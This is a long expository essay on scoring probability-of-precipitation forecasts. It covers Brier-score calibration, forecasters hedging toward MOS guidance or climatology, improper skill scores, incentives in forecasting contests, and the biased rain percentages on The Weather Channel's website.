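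The later archive favors Glahn on the national question. The paper on that archive describes its results as extending and confirming his, and Allan Murphy and T. E. Sabin reached a similar conclusion in 1986. During the years Ramage studied, local warm-season skill for 36 to 48 hours ahead rose from about 6% to about 17%, which is hard to call negligible. Ramage's doubts are easier to understand for the next day's forecast, where the gain was smaller and skill varied widely from year to year.

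Dallavalle and Dagostaro followed the series to 2004. By then, local rain forecasts for the second day were about as skillful as those for the first day had been 20 years earlier, but first-day forecasts had improved little in the previous decade. In three of the last seasons, the guidance for the second day was better than the local forecasts. Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, again found that the skill of both the guidance and the local forecasts had increased significantly since the late 1960s and early 1970s.

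### Better percentages or better weather models?

Forecasters' skill scores can rise without any improvement in their calibration. At the invented April station, the regression guidance (MOS) issued three days ahead gave probabilities of 22% and 38%. These were calibrated and improved on climatology by 3%. Ames's forecasts of 10% and 50% were also calibrated, but they improved on climatology by 19% because Ames had better information.

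Better calibration alone can also raise a skill score. If Cole learned to say 10% and 50% instead of 0% and 100%, Cole's skill score would rise from −43% to 19% without any new knowledge of the weather. The national series combines both kinds of improvement. Splitting the Brier score into its parts would separate them, but Dallavalle and Dagostaro still listed this as future work in 2004.

The size of the gain gives some idea of how much calibration could have contributed. First-period warm-season skill rose by about 8.5 points between 1966 and 1985, averaging the morning and afternoon forecasts. Where it rains on 20% of occasions, climatology has a Brier score of about 0.16, so 8.5% of that is 0.0136. For calibration to explain the whole gain, the average squared calibration error would have had to fall by that amount. The typical error in 1966 would therefore have been at least

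$$\sqrt{0.0136} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points, and the forecasts of 1985 would have had to be perfectly calibrated. Many summer forecasts are close to zero and leave little room for an error of that size. If half the forecasts were already right, the rest would have needed to be off by about 16 points.

Errors that large were possible in 1966. Brier's colleagues had made larger ones, and the Western Region's practice forecasts had included too many high probabilities. But the Philadelphia results suggest that ordinary forecasters could already do much better. Better calibration probably accounts for some of the national gain, especially at offices that were poorly calibrated at first, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

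The timing also suggests that skill improved because forecasters had better information. Averaged over the morning and afternoon forecasts, first-period skill was 22% in the warm season of 1966, rose to 25% in 1969 and returned to 22% in 1970. It averaged 23.4% over the first six warm seasons, with almost no trend. After MOS replaced the human guidance in January 1972, local skill averaged 27.4% over the next three warm seasons.

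If the score had worked mainly by making forecasters more honest or careful, its effect should have appeared in the first few years, but there is at most a hint of one before 1970. The match with MOS isn't conclusive either, because skill dropped sharply in 1975 while MOS was still in use. Dallavalle and Dagostaro attributed the gains to the gradual improvement of numerical weather prediction as a whole, and found no close connection between them and the introduction of any particular model or statistical method.

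Temperature forecasts provide a rough comparison group. The agency graded them over the same years, but they were single numbers, so the Brier score could not have improved them. The National Weather Service's 1983 summary allows a comparison of the four years to early 1970 with the four years to early 1982:

| | 1966–69 | 1978–81 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, first period: local improvement over climatology | 30.3% | 37.8% |
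| Rain, second period | 19.5% | 29.1% |
| Rain, third period | 12.3% | 22.8% |
| Temperature: average local error | 3.93°F | 3.55°F |
| Temperature: average error of guidance | 4.78°F | 3.78°F |

Temperature forecasts improved without a probability score, and the guidance again improved more than the local forecasts. The share of local temperature forecasts that missed by more than 10°F fell by about half between 1966 and 1981. By 2004, second-day forecasts of both temperature and rain were as good as first-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. This similarity suggests that probability scoring did not drive the gains in rain forecasts.

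The comparison does not rule out an effect of grading in general, because forecasters knew that headquarters was also checking their temperature forecasts. The summary lists better guidance and forecasters' greater skill in interpreting it as likely causes of the improvement in rain forecasts. Forecasters could have learned some of that skill from their scores.

Good calibration is harder to credit to the forecasters after 1972, because they could work from Model Output Statistics (MOS). MOS percentages are fitted to past data, so they tend to match the observed frequencies as long as the weather model behaves as before. A local forecaster who changed the MOS figure only slightly would keep most of its calibration, and could therefore be well calibrated without caring about the Brier score or ever looking at a calibration table.

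### Four decades later

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, tested how well calibrated the public forecasts were after more than 40 years of national scoring. Each day from November 2008 to October 2010, they collected the rain probabilities from the National Weather Service's website at 6 p.m. Eastern time. They matched 1,406,724 of these probabilities, for daytime periods one to three days ahead, with observations from 734 stations.

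| Days ahead | Cool season: average forecast | Cool season: rain frequency | Warm season: average forecast | Warm season: rain frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The forecasts were too low on average in both seasons, and the gap grew with the number of days ahead. Those of Brier's colleagues and the Western Region's beginners had been too high. Among next-day forecasts in the warm season, only those of 10% and 90% were well calibrated by the researchers' test, although those of 20% and 30% came very close.

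Part of the gap came from the website, which did not display a probability of 0% and usually left out 10% as well. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as they thought most readers would, so each hidden 10% forecast was recorded 10 points too low. For the next day in the warm season, hidden 10% forecasts could explain the entire 3-point gap if they made up 30% of all forecasts. For the third day, they would have to make up 60%, which is much harder to believe.

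The website's blanks also can't explain the errors in the middle of the scale. Adding about 5 points to each next-day forecast between 40% and 80% would have improved calibration. Bickel and colleagues suggest that rounding was partly to blame, with "40%" standing for anything from 40% to 50%. Rounding down would produce this pattern, unlike rounding to the nearest 10%.

These results sound worse than they are, because the test was strict. If a stated probability f is right, then with N independent forecasts the observed frequency should fall, 99% of the time, within

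$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

For 10,000 forecasts of 50%, the test allows an error of only 1.3 percentage points, so forecasters can fail it with errors too small for most people to notice in daily life. The test also treats every forecast as independent, although one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations on the same day. Allowing for this would widen the accepted range, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not do so.

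An error of 5 percentage points in a forecast probability adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, compared with an average score of 0.110 for next-day forecasts in the warm season. Bickel and colleagues found that resolution added about ten times as much to the skill score as miscalibration subtracted. In the Northwest, for example, resolution added 41 percentage points to the skill score for next-day forecasts in the warm season. The skill score was 39.5%, so perfect calibration would have raised it by only a point or two.

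Calibration error also changed little with the number of days ahead, while resolution fell steadily. This pattern is expected if forecasters know less about later days but express what they know about equally well. By this standard, the public forecasts of 2008–2010 were fairly well calibrated, with a persistent tendency toward understatement. Decades of scoring had not removed that tendency, even though a simple table of past results would have revealed it.

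### Feedback, practice and the score

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs are right. A forecaster who sincerely believes the chance of rain is 90% when it is really 50% has to find out how often it rained after previous 90% forecasts to correct the error.

The American program supplied this information together with the score, for example in the Western Region's monthly printouts. Forecasters were also gaining practice every day. A comparison of forecasts before and after 1966 would therefore not separate the effect of the incentive from the effects of feedback, training and experience.

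Forecasters can detect large errors from feedback sooner than small ones. Suppose a forecaster says 70% when the true chance is 50%. After 25 such forecasts, the 20-point gap is twice the standard error of the observed frequency, so a forecaster who keeps a tally has good reason to suspect a problem. Detecting a 10-point gap equally clearly takes about 100 forecasts, and a 5-point gap takes about 400. A single forecaster can discover gross overconfidence within a season or two but may need many years to detect a 5-point bias in one part of the scale, while an agency that pools its forecasters' predictions can detect that bias in days.

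An experiment in the Netherlands came closer to testing feedback directly. From 1980, forecasters at Zierikzee gave probabilities for wind, visibility and rain, and after the first year Allan Murphy and Harald Daan showed them their results. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) compares the first year with the second. The forecasters' probabilities were generally too high in the first year and were better calibrated in the second.

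Feedback should have this effect, and a bias shared by a whole office is the easiest kind to correct. However, the forecasters also had another year of practice by then, and the study had no group that practiced without feedback, so its title rightly names experience alongside feedback. The weather also differed between the two years, though that was more likely to change the skill scores than to correct a general habit of giving high probabilities.

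Experiments outside meteorology can separate some of these causes. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, people forecast inflation and then learned the actual figures. Their forecasts had been too high and too confident, and feedback reduced both errors. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. If people had only been trying harder because they were being shown their results, the improvement should have faded. The researchers therefore concluded that the participants had learned about their own biases.

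More feedback did not produce a larger improvement, which fits the idea that people need to hear about a bias only once. Correcting the bias also did not clearly reduce the overall error. Feedback made the forecasts more erratic, which canceled the benefit in one experiment. The same could happen in a weather office if forecasters raised or lowered their percentages after every unlucky month.

The participants were forecasting inflation from past figures, not rain from weather maps, so the size of the effect may differ for weather forecasters. But the mechanism fits the weather record well. Feedback quickly reveals large errors, such as those of Brier's colleagues, the western stations and the first year at Zierikzee. Smaller errors lasted much longer and had very little effect on forecasters' Brier scores.

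None of these studies compares forecasters who received feedback and a score with forecasters who received the same feedback but no score, so we can't tell how much the incentive adds. The best-supported explanation is that weather models produced most of the gain in skill, while feedback and practice corrected the worst errors in calibration. The Brier score helped by making it pointless to exaggerate and by giving weather services a reason to keep records that forecasters could learn from.

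## Hedging toward climatology, guidance and rivals

Honest forecasters move toward climatology as their information gets worse. At the April station, Ames forecasts either 10% or 50% with the morning map. Three days ahead, when a weather model mistakes 30% of each type of day for the other, the honest forecasts are 22% and 38%. A forecaster who has the morning map and believes 50% but writes 38% is hedging, even though the public sees the same number as in an honest three-day forecast.

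A calibration diagram plots how often it rained against the stated probability, and it can reveal some of this shading. If Ames shades 10% to 20% and 50% to 40%, the diagram shows both errors. But an honest forecaster who trusted the map too little would produce the same diagram.

The diagram can also look perfect when a forecaster hedges every day. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dunn, trusts the map too much and believes the chance is 0% on settled days and 60% on unsettled ones. To avoid bold forecasts, Dunn moves each number a third of the way to 30%, giving 10% and 50%. Dunn's record then matches Ames's, with perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.17. Forecasting what Dunn really believed would have scored a worse 0.18. Dunn expected hedging to hurt the score, but it helped because it happened to cancel the overconfidence.

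### Asking the forecasters

A direct way to learn whether forecasters' official forecasts match their beliefs is to ask them for both. Murphy and Winkler first surveyed forecasters at the Travelers Weather Service and published the answers in 1971. The forecasters differed in which sources of information they relied on most and in what order they consulted them, and the same forecaster might change the order with the weather. In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent the National Weather Service a questionnaire about twice as long. It asked forecasters how their own judgments, expressed as probabilities, related to the official probabilities of precipitation (PoPs) they issued, and what made the two differ.

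The 689 replies came from all four regions of the contiguous United States. The Central Region returned 89% of its forms and the Western Region 58%. Murphy and Winkler attributed this difference largely to how their regional contacts had chosen participants, and they thought some offices had received more forms than they had forecasters. They also printed half the forms with the answers in reverse order to check whether people favored whichever answer came first.

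About half the forecasters said that their impression of how the public understood PoPs affected their forecasts. Some moved their numbers toward 0% or 100%, and others toward climatology. This is the best direct evidence that American forecasters hedged, and the admissions are probably genuine, because forecasters had little reason to confess to a misreport they didn't make. But it doesn't mean that half of them hedged on every shift. A forecaster who changed a number because of the public's reading on one shift in fifty could have answered yes, and so could one who was affected in some other way.

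Hedging in opposite directions is hard to see in a national archive. Suppose some forecasters say 70% when they believe 60%, and an equal number say 70% when they believe 80%. If all their beliefs are well calibrated, it will rain after 70% of these forecasts, so the calibration diagram will look normal and the hedging will appear only as poorer resolution.

A forecaster who was not hedging could also issue the wrong number by using something other than the official definition of a PoP. Most respondents did not prefer that definition. Besides those who favored the chance of rain somewhere in the area, Winkler and Murphy counted 14.5% who favored the share of the area that would get wet and 9.8% who gave other answers. A forecaster who believed there was a 30% chance of rain at the gauge and a 50% chance somewhere in the county might sincerely write 50%. Verification at the gauge would make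 that forecaster seem to overstate the chance of rain.

The forecasters in the survey who hedged were thinking of the public, and the Brier score gave them no reason to raise or lower their probabilities. Some meteorologists would not call this hedging. Hogan reserves the word for forecasts that depart from the forecaster's true belief in order to improve a score. Forecasters may also have hedged in that sense, and one in Idaho thought the agency was encouraging them to.

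### Does comparison with MOS reward hedging?

The National Weather Service compared its forecasters with MOS as well as with climatology. In *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy* (2002), Leslie Colin of the Boise office argued that the comparison with MOS distorted forecasts. Colin expected forecasters competing with MOS to learn to forecast a probability between the MOS figure and their true belief, and to get better at weighing costs and benefits instead of at forecasting.

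In Colin's first example, MOS gives a 50% chance of rain, which scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who says 0% does better than MOS by 0.25 if it stays dry and worse by 0.75 if it rains. Because the penalty is three times the reward, Colin concluded that the forecaster would be foolish to say 0%, however strongly they felt it was right.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the forecaster should also consider how likely each result is. Someone who is 90% sure of dry weather expects to gain 0.9 × 0.25 and lose 0.1 × 0.75, an average gain of 0.15. The three-to-one penalty should deter only forecasters who put the chance of rain above 25%, and they shouldn't be forecasting 0% anyway.

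The same holds for any guidance and any belief. If MOS says m, the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected improvement over MOS is

$$(m-q)^2-(p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term once MOS has issued its forecast. The second is the usual Brier penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the forecaster reports q. Subtracting the MOS score therefore changes the forecaster's total but not the best probability to report.

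Colin makes a better point in the second example. MOS gives 30%, forecaster A gives 10%, and it stays dry, so A improves on MOS by 0.08 (0.09 − 0.01). On another forecast, MOS gives 50%, forecaster B gives 40%, and it again stays dry, so B improves on MOS by 0.09 (0.25 − 0.16). A gave the better forecast and changed the guidance more, but B shows the larger improvement because MOS had left B more room for it. Ranking them on these figures would be unfair to A. That is a good reason to compare forecasters on the same days, but it gives neither a reason to hedge. If both forecasters' probabilities were right, A's change would improve the score by 0.04 on average and B's by only 0.01.

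Colin proposed ignoring the Brier scores and squaring the difference between the forecast and MOS. The forecaster would gain that amount for moving from MOS in the right direction and lose it for moving in the wrong one. A would gain 0.04 and B 0.01, ranking them in the order Colin wanted. Colin hoped that equal rewards and penalties would let forecasters concentrate on the weather.

They would have the opposite effect. Suppose that MOS says 50% and the forecaster believes 30%. A lower forecast has a 70% chance of being a move in the right direction and a 30% chance of being wrong, so on average it earns 0.4 times the squared distance from MOS. The forecaster can increase this simply by moving farther away:

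| Report | Expected improvement over MOS | Expected points under Colin's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.05 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| 30% (the true belief) | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 50% (copying MOS) | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The existing comparison gives the best score for saying 30%, but Colin's remedy gives more than six times as many points for saying 0% as for saying 30%. It can even reward moving in the direction the forecaster thinks is wrong. If the MOS forecast is 30% and the forecaster believes 40%, raising the forecast to 40% loses 0.002 points on average, while cutting it to 0% gains 0.018. Like absolute error, the remedy has the defect of giving the best average score for 0% whenever the forecaster thinks rain is less likely than not, and for 100% whenever they think it more likely.

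Colin could still be right about how forecasters behave. The proof of propriety assumes that they care about their average result, and losing to a computer may hurt more than beating it pleases. Take a forecaster who believes 10% when MOS says 50%, and who minds a loss to MOS four times as much as they enjoy a gain of the same size. This person does best by treating the 10% chance of rain as if it were

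$$\frac{4\times 0.1}{4\times 0.1+0.9}\approx 0.31$$

and saying 31%, about halfway between the belief and MOS. That is just the compromise Colin described. The cause would be the forecaster's dislike of losing, which supervisors could make worse by asking about every defeat and taking the victories for granted.

Colin relies on worked examples, with no set of real forecasts and no interviews. The paper still shows that a working forecaster believed the comparison encouraged hedging, and such a belief can change behavior even if the arithmetic behind it is wrong. Colin also objects to forecasters who build up a good total by adjusting the MOS probability slightly on many days. Sixteen justified changes of 5 points add as much to the total as one of 20 points, so a season's total can hide the few occasions when a forecaster made a large difference. Sangster and Manker's table of local forecasts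 against guidance would have shown those occasions without changing the score.

### Skill scores that punish honesty

Subtracting a rival's score from a forecaster's own does not encourage hedging, but dividing by it may. In 1973, Murphy examined two skill scores that express the Brier score relative to a reference, one calculated separately for each forecast and the other for a whole collection of forecasts. He found both to be improper, and the first could encourage considerable hedging.

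A simple version of the first kind shows how. For each day, divide the forecaster's Brier score by the score that climatology got on that day, subtract the result from 1, and average over the days. At the April station, climatology says 30%, so it scores 0.49 when it rains and 0.09 when it stays dry. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies an error far more than dividing by 0.49 does. A forecaster should therefore worry much more about saying a high number on a dry day than about saying a low number on a wet one. If climatology is c and the forecaster believes q, the best report is

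$$p=\frac{q\,c^2}{q\,c^2+(1-q)(1-c)^2}$$

| Belief | Best report when climatology is 30% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 62% |

On an unsettled day, Ames believes the chance of rain is 50%. Forecasting 50% gives an expected skill of −0.64, much worse than climatology, while forecasting 16% gives +0.14. This distortion pushes almost all forecasts toward 0% rather than toward climatology, because dry weather is more common and climatology is hard to beat on dry days.

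The second kind of skill score divides the forecaster's total score over the whole collection by the total for climatology, so one day's weather has little effect on the denominator. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% on all the other days, and Ames believes it is 50% today. With ten forecasts in the collection, Ames does best by saying about 45%. With a hundred, Ames does best by saying about 49.5%, which no forecaster could distinguish from 50%. This fits Murphy's estimate that the incentive to hedge nearly vanishes at about 100 forecasts.

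The agency's skill scores were of this safer kind. A station issued about 180 morning forecasts for each period in a half-year season, comfortably above Murphy's mark. If five forecasters shared the work, each would have made about 36. Dickey's advice to keep personal records might have led some forecasters to track their own skill scores for a single period. They would have had slightly more reason to shade their forecasts, but the gain would still have been tiny.

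An agency can remove the problem by dividing by a constant. If climatology comes from earlier years and puts the chance of rain at 30%, its long-run Brier score is 0.21, and the agency can use that number whatever the season brings. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score is then proper. It is improper if the reference is the frequency of rain in the sample being graded, although the effect shrinks as the sample grows. They correct a 2004 paper by Simon Mason that called the second version proper. The mistake is easy to make because the Brier score in the numerator is strictly proper and the skill score looks like a simple rescaling of it.

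### Which unskilled forecaster to beat

A skill score of zero means only that a forecaster matched the reference, and more than one kind of unskilled forecast can serve as the reference. Cole, who said 0% on the settled April days and 100% on the unsettled ones, scored 0.30, which is 43% worse than climatology. Someone who says 100% on a random 30% of days and 0% on the rest would be wrong on 42% of days on average and score 0.42. Cole's score is 29% better than that.

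Cole's skill is therefore negative or positive, depending on the reference. An equitable score would remove the ambiguity, but a proper score that averages separate forecasts cannot be equitable. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect, but have not proved, that the conflict extends to skill scores whose reference depends on the sample. Mason instead tried a reference that changes with the forecasts being evaluated. This ensures that unskilled forecasters never expect a negative result, but it also means that a positive result no longer proves skill.

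Jolliffe and Stephenson, who put propriety first, suggest asking whether a forecaster beats the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score gives the same probability every time. By that test Cole has no skill. Alternatively, an agency could avoid the word "skill" and publish the scores side by side, which still shows who did better.

A poorly chosen reference can also make climatology look skillful. Suppose it rains on 10% of days at a desert station and on 50% of days at a coastal one. The forecasters at both stations ignore the weather maps and issue the local climatology every day. Their average Brier score is 0.17. If headquarters pools the two stations and uses the overall frequency of 30% as its reference, the reference scores 0.21 and the forecasters appear to have a skill of 19%, the same as Ames achieved by reading the morning map.

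Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how large the effect can become. Hamill had grown suspicious because forecasts of wind speed five days ahead had scored as highly skillful in one of his earlier papers, contrary to all experience. To isolate the cause, he and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The temperature on each island varies randomly around its own fixed average, one above zero and one below, so the best anyone can do is draw forecasts from the island's climatology. They simulated 40,000 days on each island, with 100 random forecasts a day, and scored the forecast probability that the temperature would be above zero.

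The true skill was always zero, but when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the measured skill rose steadily as they moved the two averages apart. If each average is one standard deviation from zero, the chance of a temperature above zero is 84% on one island and 16% on the other, while the pooled reference is 50% for both. The skill score is then about 46%. Real skill would add to this score, so pooling also makes a good forecaster harder to distinguish from a mediocre one.

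Calculating the reference separately for each climate removes the false skill. The local references at the desert and coastal stations score 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The National Weather Service had done much the same since 1966 by using each station's frequency of rain in each month, so the difference in climate between Arizona and Oregon doesn't inflate its national skill figures.

Even with local references, the choice of average matters. If headquarters adds up the scores before dividing, a 20% improvement at the coastal station counts nearly three times as much as a 20% improvement at the desert one, because there is more uncertainty to reduce at the coast. Averaging the two stations' skill scores weights them equally. Hamill and Juras offer both methods, and think averaging the skill scores may be closer to what forecasters expect a skill score to mean.

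### Prizes for finishing first

A proper score rewards honesty when a forecaster wants the best average score, but not necessarily when the forecaster wants to finish first. Suppose ten forecasters compete over 25 days, and all ten know that each day has a 50% chance of rain. Nine say 50% every day and score exactly 0.25 whether or not it rains. The tenth says 60% every day and expects a slightly worse score of 0.26.

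The tenth forecaster beats all the others if it rains on 14 or more of the 25 days, which happens 34.5% of the time. Otherwise the nine honest forecasters tie, and each has a one-in-nine chance of the prize, or 7.3% overall. If the tenth had also said 50%, all ten would have tied, with a 10% chance each. Misreporting therefore worsens the tenth forecaster's expected score but more than triples the chance of winning. Saying 51% would win half the time, but a rival who guessed this could say 52% and take nearly all those wins. When several forecasters compete for first place, their forecasts therefore move away from the probabilities they believe.

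Luck strongly affects who wins a contest this short. If the same ten forecasters competed over 900 such days, the one who said 60% would need rain on more than 495 of them to win, which would happen only about 0.1% of the time. Only small exaggerations would still improve a forecaster's chance of winning.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler studied this kind of competition in 2007 and found that forecasters who want to outdo one another have reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Jens Witkowski and colleagues later proposed awarding prizes by lottery, with odds that depend on a proper score. In a simple version for the ten forecasters above, each starts with a 10% chance of the prize. The organizer then adds a tenth of the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score beats the average of the other nine, or subtracts a tenth of the shortfall. The forecaster who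 says 60% now has a 9.9% chance on average and would do better to say 50%. The drawback of a lottery is that the best forecaster often doesn't win.

Forecasting in weather offices was not a contest of this kind. The Western Region compared its stations in the 1960s, but each station's result combined several people's forecasts over a year. A forecaster who made exaggerated forecasts to raise the station's rank would have taken most of the risk of embarrassment for a small share of the credit. Forecasters may still have competed informally, which the archives would not record.

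### How far forecasters follow the guidance

Forecasters who copy the guidance aren't necessarily hedging. If they start at 50%, see a MOS figure of 30% and lower their estimate because MOS is usually right, they honestly believe the new number. They are hedging only if they still believe 50% but write 30% because it is safer.

An experiment in the winter of 1972–73 recorded forecasters' probabilities of rain before and after they saw the guidance. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle first studied all the other information and wrote down their probabilities. They then looked at an early version of MOS and made their official forecasts. On average they moved about a fifth of the way toward the computer's number. At that rate, a forecaster who had written 50% and then saw 30% would forecast about 46%.

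The forecasters were not simply deferring to MOS. They may even have moved too little toward it in Montana, where it scored slightly better than they did. In Seattle they were right to hold back, because MOS gave an average rain probability of 43% and scored worse than their own forecasts, which averaged 35%. The guidance probably had less effect because the forecasters had already settled on a probability before they saw it. Mountains also affect rainfall in both areas, and the early MOS accounted for them poorly.

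The guidance soon became much harder to improve on. Around 1969 local forecasters led it by about 10 points of skill in the first warm-season period. At a station where it rains on 20% of occasions, that lead equals 0.016 in Brier score, the same as the gain from changing every guidance probability by about 13 percentage points when the changes are justified. By 1985 the lead was 2.5 points of skill, or 0.004 in Brier score, equivalent to justified changes of about 6 percentage points. The Brier score was proper in both years, but a forecaster who copied the guidance all summer would have lost only a quarter as much in 1985 as in 1969, so forecasters had less reason to spend time studying the maps.

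In 1977 Leonard Snellman, who had helped run the 1972 survey in the Western Region, warned of "meteorological cancer", his term for forecasters' growing habit of passing on computer output instead of practicing meteorology. He feared that they would lose the ability to notice when the computer was wrong.

The national record up to 1985 gives his diagnosis limited support. Forecasters still outscored the guidance for the first period, which they could not have done if every office had simply copied it. For 36 to 48 hours ahead, their lead had almost disappeared. This could be because forecasters had stopped trying or because the guidance had come to include most of what they knew, and the scores alone cannot show which.

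Forecasters today have even stronger guidance. The National Weather Service supplies its offices with the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many weather models and corrects it statistically. An office that leaves the blend unchanged issues a respectable forecast that matches those of neighboring offices that do the same. A forecaster who changes it does extra work and risks being conspicuously wrong, for an average gain that is barely detectable in a season's Brier scores.

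### What observers saw in forecast offices

Two sociologists have watched government forecasters at work. For *Authors of the Storm*, Fine studied local offices, the national Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma and the headquarters in Washington. For *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha spent years in a single office in the Northeast, which the book calls Neborough. Daipha arrived shortly before the agency stopped writing its forecasts as text and began drawing them on maps, and the change revealed some pressures that usually go unmentioned.

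Agency policy lets local forecasters make the final decision. Even the Storm Prediction Center's forecasts are only guidance to them, on the principle that local staff know the local weather and the local public. But the agency also joins the maps from 122 offices into one national forecast, so if two neighboring offices disagree about tomorrow's clouds, the map may show a break at their boundary.

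One afternoon a Neborough forecaster, whom Daipha calls Norm, was half an hour past his deadline and trying to send a forecast with 39 elements. The office to the north asked him to change the timing of his cloud cover so that the two forecasts would agree. Norm checked the guidance and the satellite pictures and could not see where that office had got the idea. He told them he could make the change, then added, "Do I think it's going to happen? That's a different answer." He moved the cloud cover to 40% for 7 a.m. and started sending the forecast again.

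Norm hedged by knowingly issuing a forecast he did not believe. He changed an amount of cloud, not a probability, to get along with a neighbor. A better scoring rule would not have stopped him. The next day his colleague Peter complained that forecasters could not verify some of what the new system required of them.

Most consultation between offices is harder to classify. In a handover that Daipha recorded, a forecaster named Dick told his replacement, Margaret, that severe storms were possible that day. He had talked it over with a colleague in the next office and thought the upper air was just cold enough. He also pointed to storms upstream that might stabilize the air before it arrived, and admitted he was not entirely confident. Dick may have changed his mind because he learned something from the conversation, or he may have gone along with the other office, and he might not have been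 able to say how much of each there was.

Neborough's forecasters sometimes discussed verification during these handovers, along with the models, the neighboring offices and puzzling reports from storm spotters. They clearly thought about how accurate their forecasts would prove, but worrying that yesterday's rain fell outside the forecast period doesn't mean a forecaster is changing forecasts to improve a score. The incidents in which Daipha shows someone bending a forecast involve other people's expectations. The evidence for deliberate misreporting to improve a Brier score is anecdotal, and Colin's warning from Boise is the most explicit piece of it.

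One office is also a small sample. Fine compared the cultures of three offices and concluded that it was almost as if "122 organizational experiments" were under way at once. Some offices may have competed with MOS on the monthly verification figures, while others may have filed the figures without reading them.

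## Forecasts shaded for the audience

A commercial forecaster's income depends on viewers and readers, who rarely keep a record of forecasts. Even among government forecasters, whose employer was grading them, about half admitted in the 1972 survey that what they thought the public understood affected the probabilities they gave. A company that answers mainly to its audience is freer to adjust a percentage for its effect on them.

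The Weather Channel, an American cable network with a popular website, reached more than 87 million households in 2008. It did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, copied the rain probabilities from the website every day for 14 months from November 2004. They started with one city in each state, then dropped eight because the nearest weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation. They collected 169,163 forecasts for the remaining 42 cities, ranging from the same day to nine days ahead.

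The most common same-day forecast was 20%, which the website showed 4,930 times. If those forecasts had been calibrated, rain would have followed nearly 1,000 of them. It followed about 270, or 5.5%. Yet same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated by a strict statistical test. The excess was much larger in summer:

| Same-day forecasts | Average forecast | Rain frequency | Skill score |
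|---|---|---|---|
| Cool season | 21.0% | 18.1% | 44.3% |
| Warm season | 26.2% | 17.6% | 22.5% |

Part of the same-day excess could come from how Bickel and Kim checked the forecasts. They ignored rain that fell before they collected the forecast, so a percentage that still covered the early morning would look too high. But the next-day forecasts, which they checked over the full period from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., showed the same pattern. The company also used the highest hourly probability as the figure for all 12 hours. That should have made the forecasts too low, because rain is more likely at some point in 12 hours than in any single hour.

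Saying 20% when the real chance is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score. The website did this so often that correcting the 20% forecasts alone would have raised its same-day skill score from about 36% to 40%.

### How much worse is a missed rain?

The statistician and writer Nate Silver attributes the excess to commercial motives. In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), he calls it deliberate. People curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but they take unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told Silver that "if it has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble."

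A small change to the Brier score can represent this motive. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p, and minds an error on a wet day a times as much as an equal error on a dry one. The expected loss is

$$a\,q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

and the report that makes it smallest is

$$p=\frac{aq}{aq+1-q}$$

When a is 1, this is the ordinary Brier score and the best report is q. A larger a multiplies the odds of rain in the best report by a. A stated 20% is odds of 0.25, and a true 5.5% is odds of about 0.058. A forecaster who privately believed the correct 5.5% would therefore have to mind missed rain about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm to report 20%.

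That is a believable number for someone who reads angry mail. But a forecaster with the same dislike of missed rain should exaggerate across the whole scale:

| Stated chance | Rain frequency predicted by a = 4.3 | Observed rain frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 13% | between 36% and 44% |
| 60% | 26% | between 55% and 65% |
| 80% | 48% | between 76% and 84% |

The last three rows give the observed ranges within which Bickel and Kim's test counts a forecast as calibrated. The predictions fall far outside all three ranges, so a constant dislike of missed rain cannot explain the record.

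Fear of blame could still explain a bias limited to low probabilities. Suppose people blame the forecaster only when they left the umbrella at home, and they leave it at home only when the forecast probability of rain is very low. The forecaster then has good reason to raise 5% to 20% and none to change 40%. A forecaster with this motive should be most afraid of saying 0%, yet The Weather Channel said 0% in a quarter of its same-day forecasts.

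### Partly cloudy, isolated thunder

Bickel and Kim give a more mundane explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited a description of the weather, perhaps changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering percentages themselves. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers needed to match the new description. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it apparently treated 5% and 25% as nearly equivalent. After a forecaster had edited the description, a low percentage told readers little about the chance of rain.

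This explanation predicts miscalibrated forecasts below 30% and calibrated ones above it, which is close to what Bickel and Kim found. It may also explain why the website showed 10% only half as often as 20%. It doesn't explain as well why the errors were mostly upward, and Bickel and Kim offer it only as a possibility. They couldn't test it by comparing the computer's percentages with the edited ones, because they had only the published numbers.

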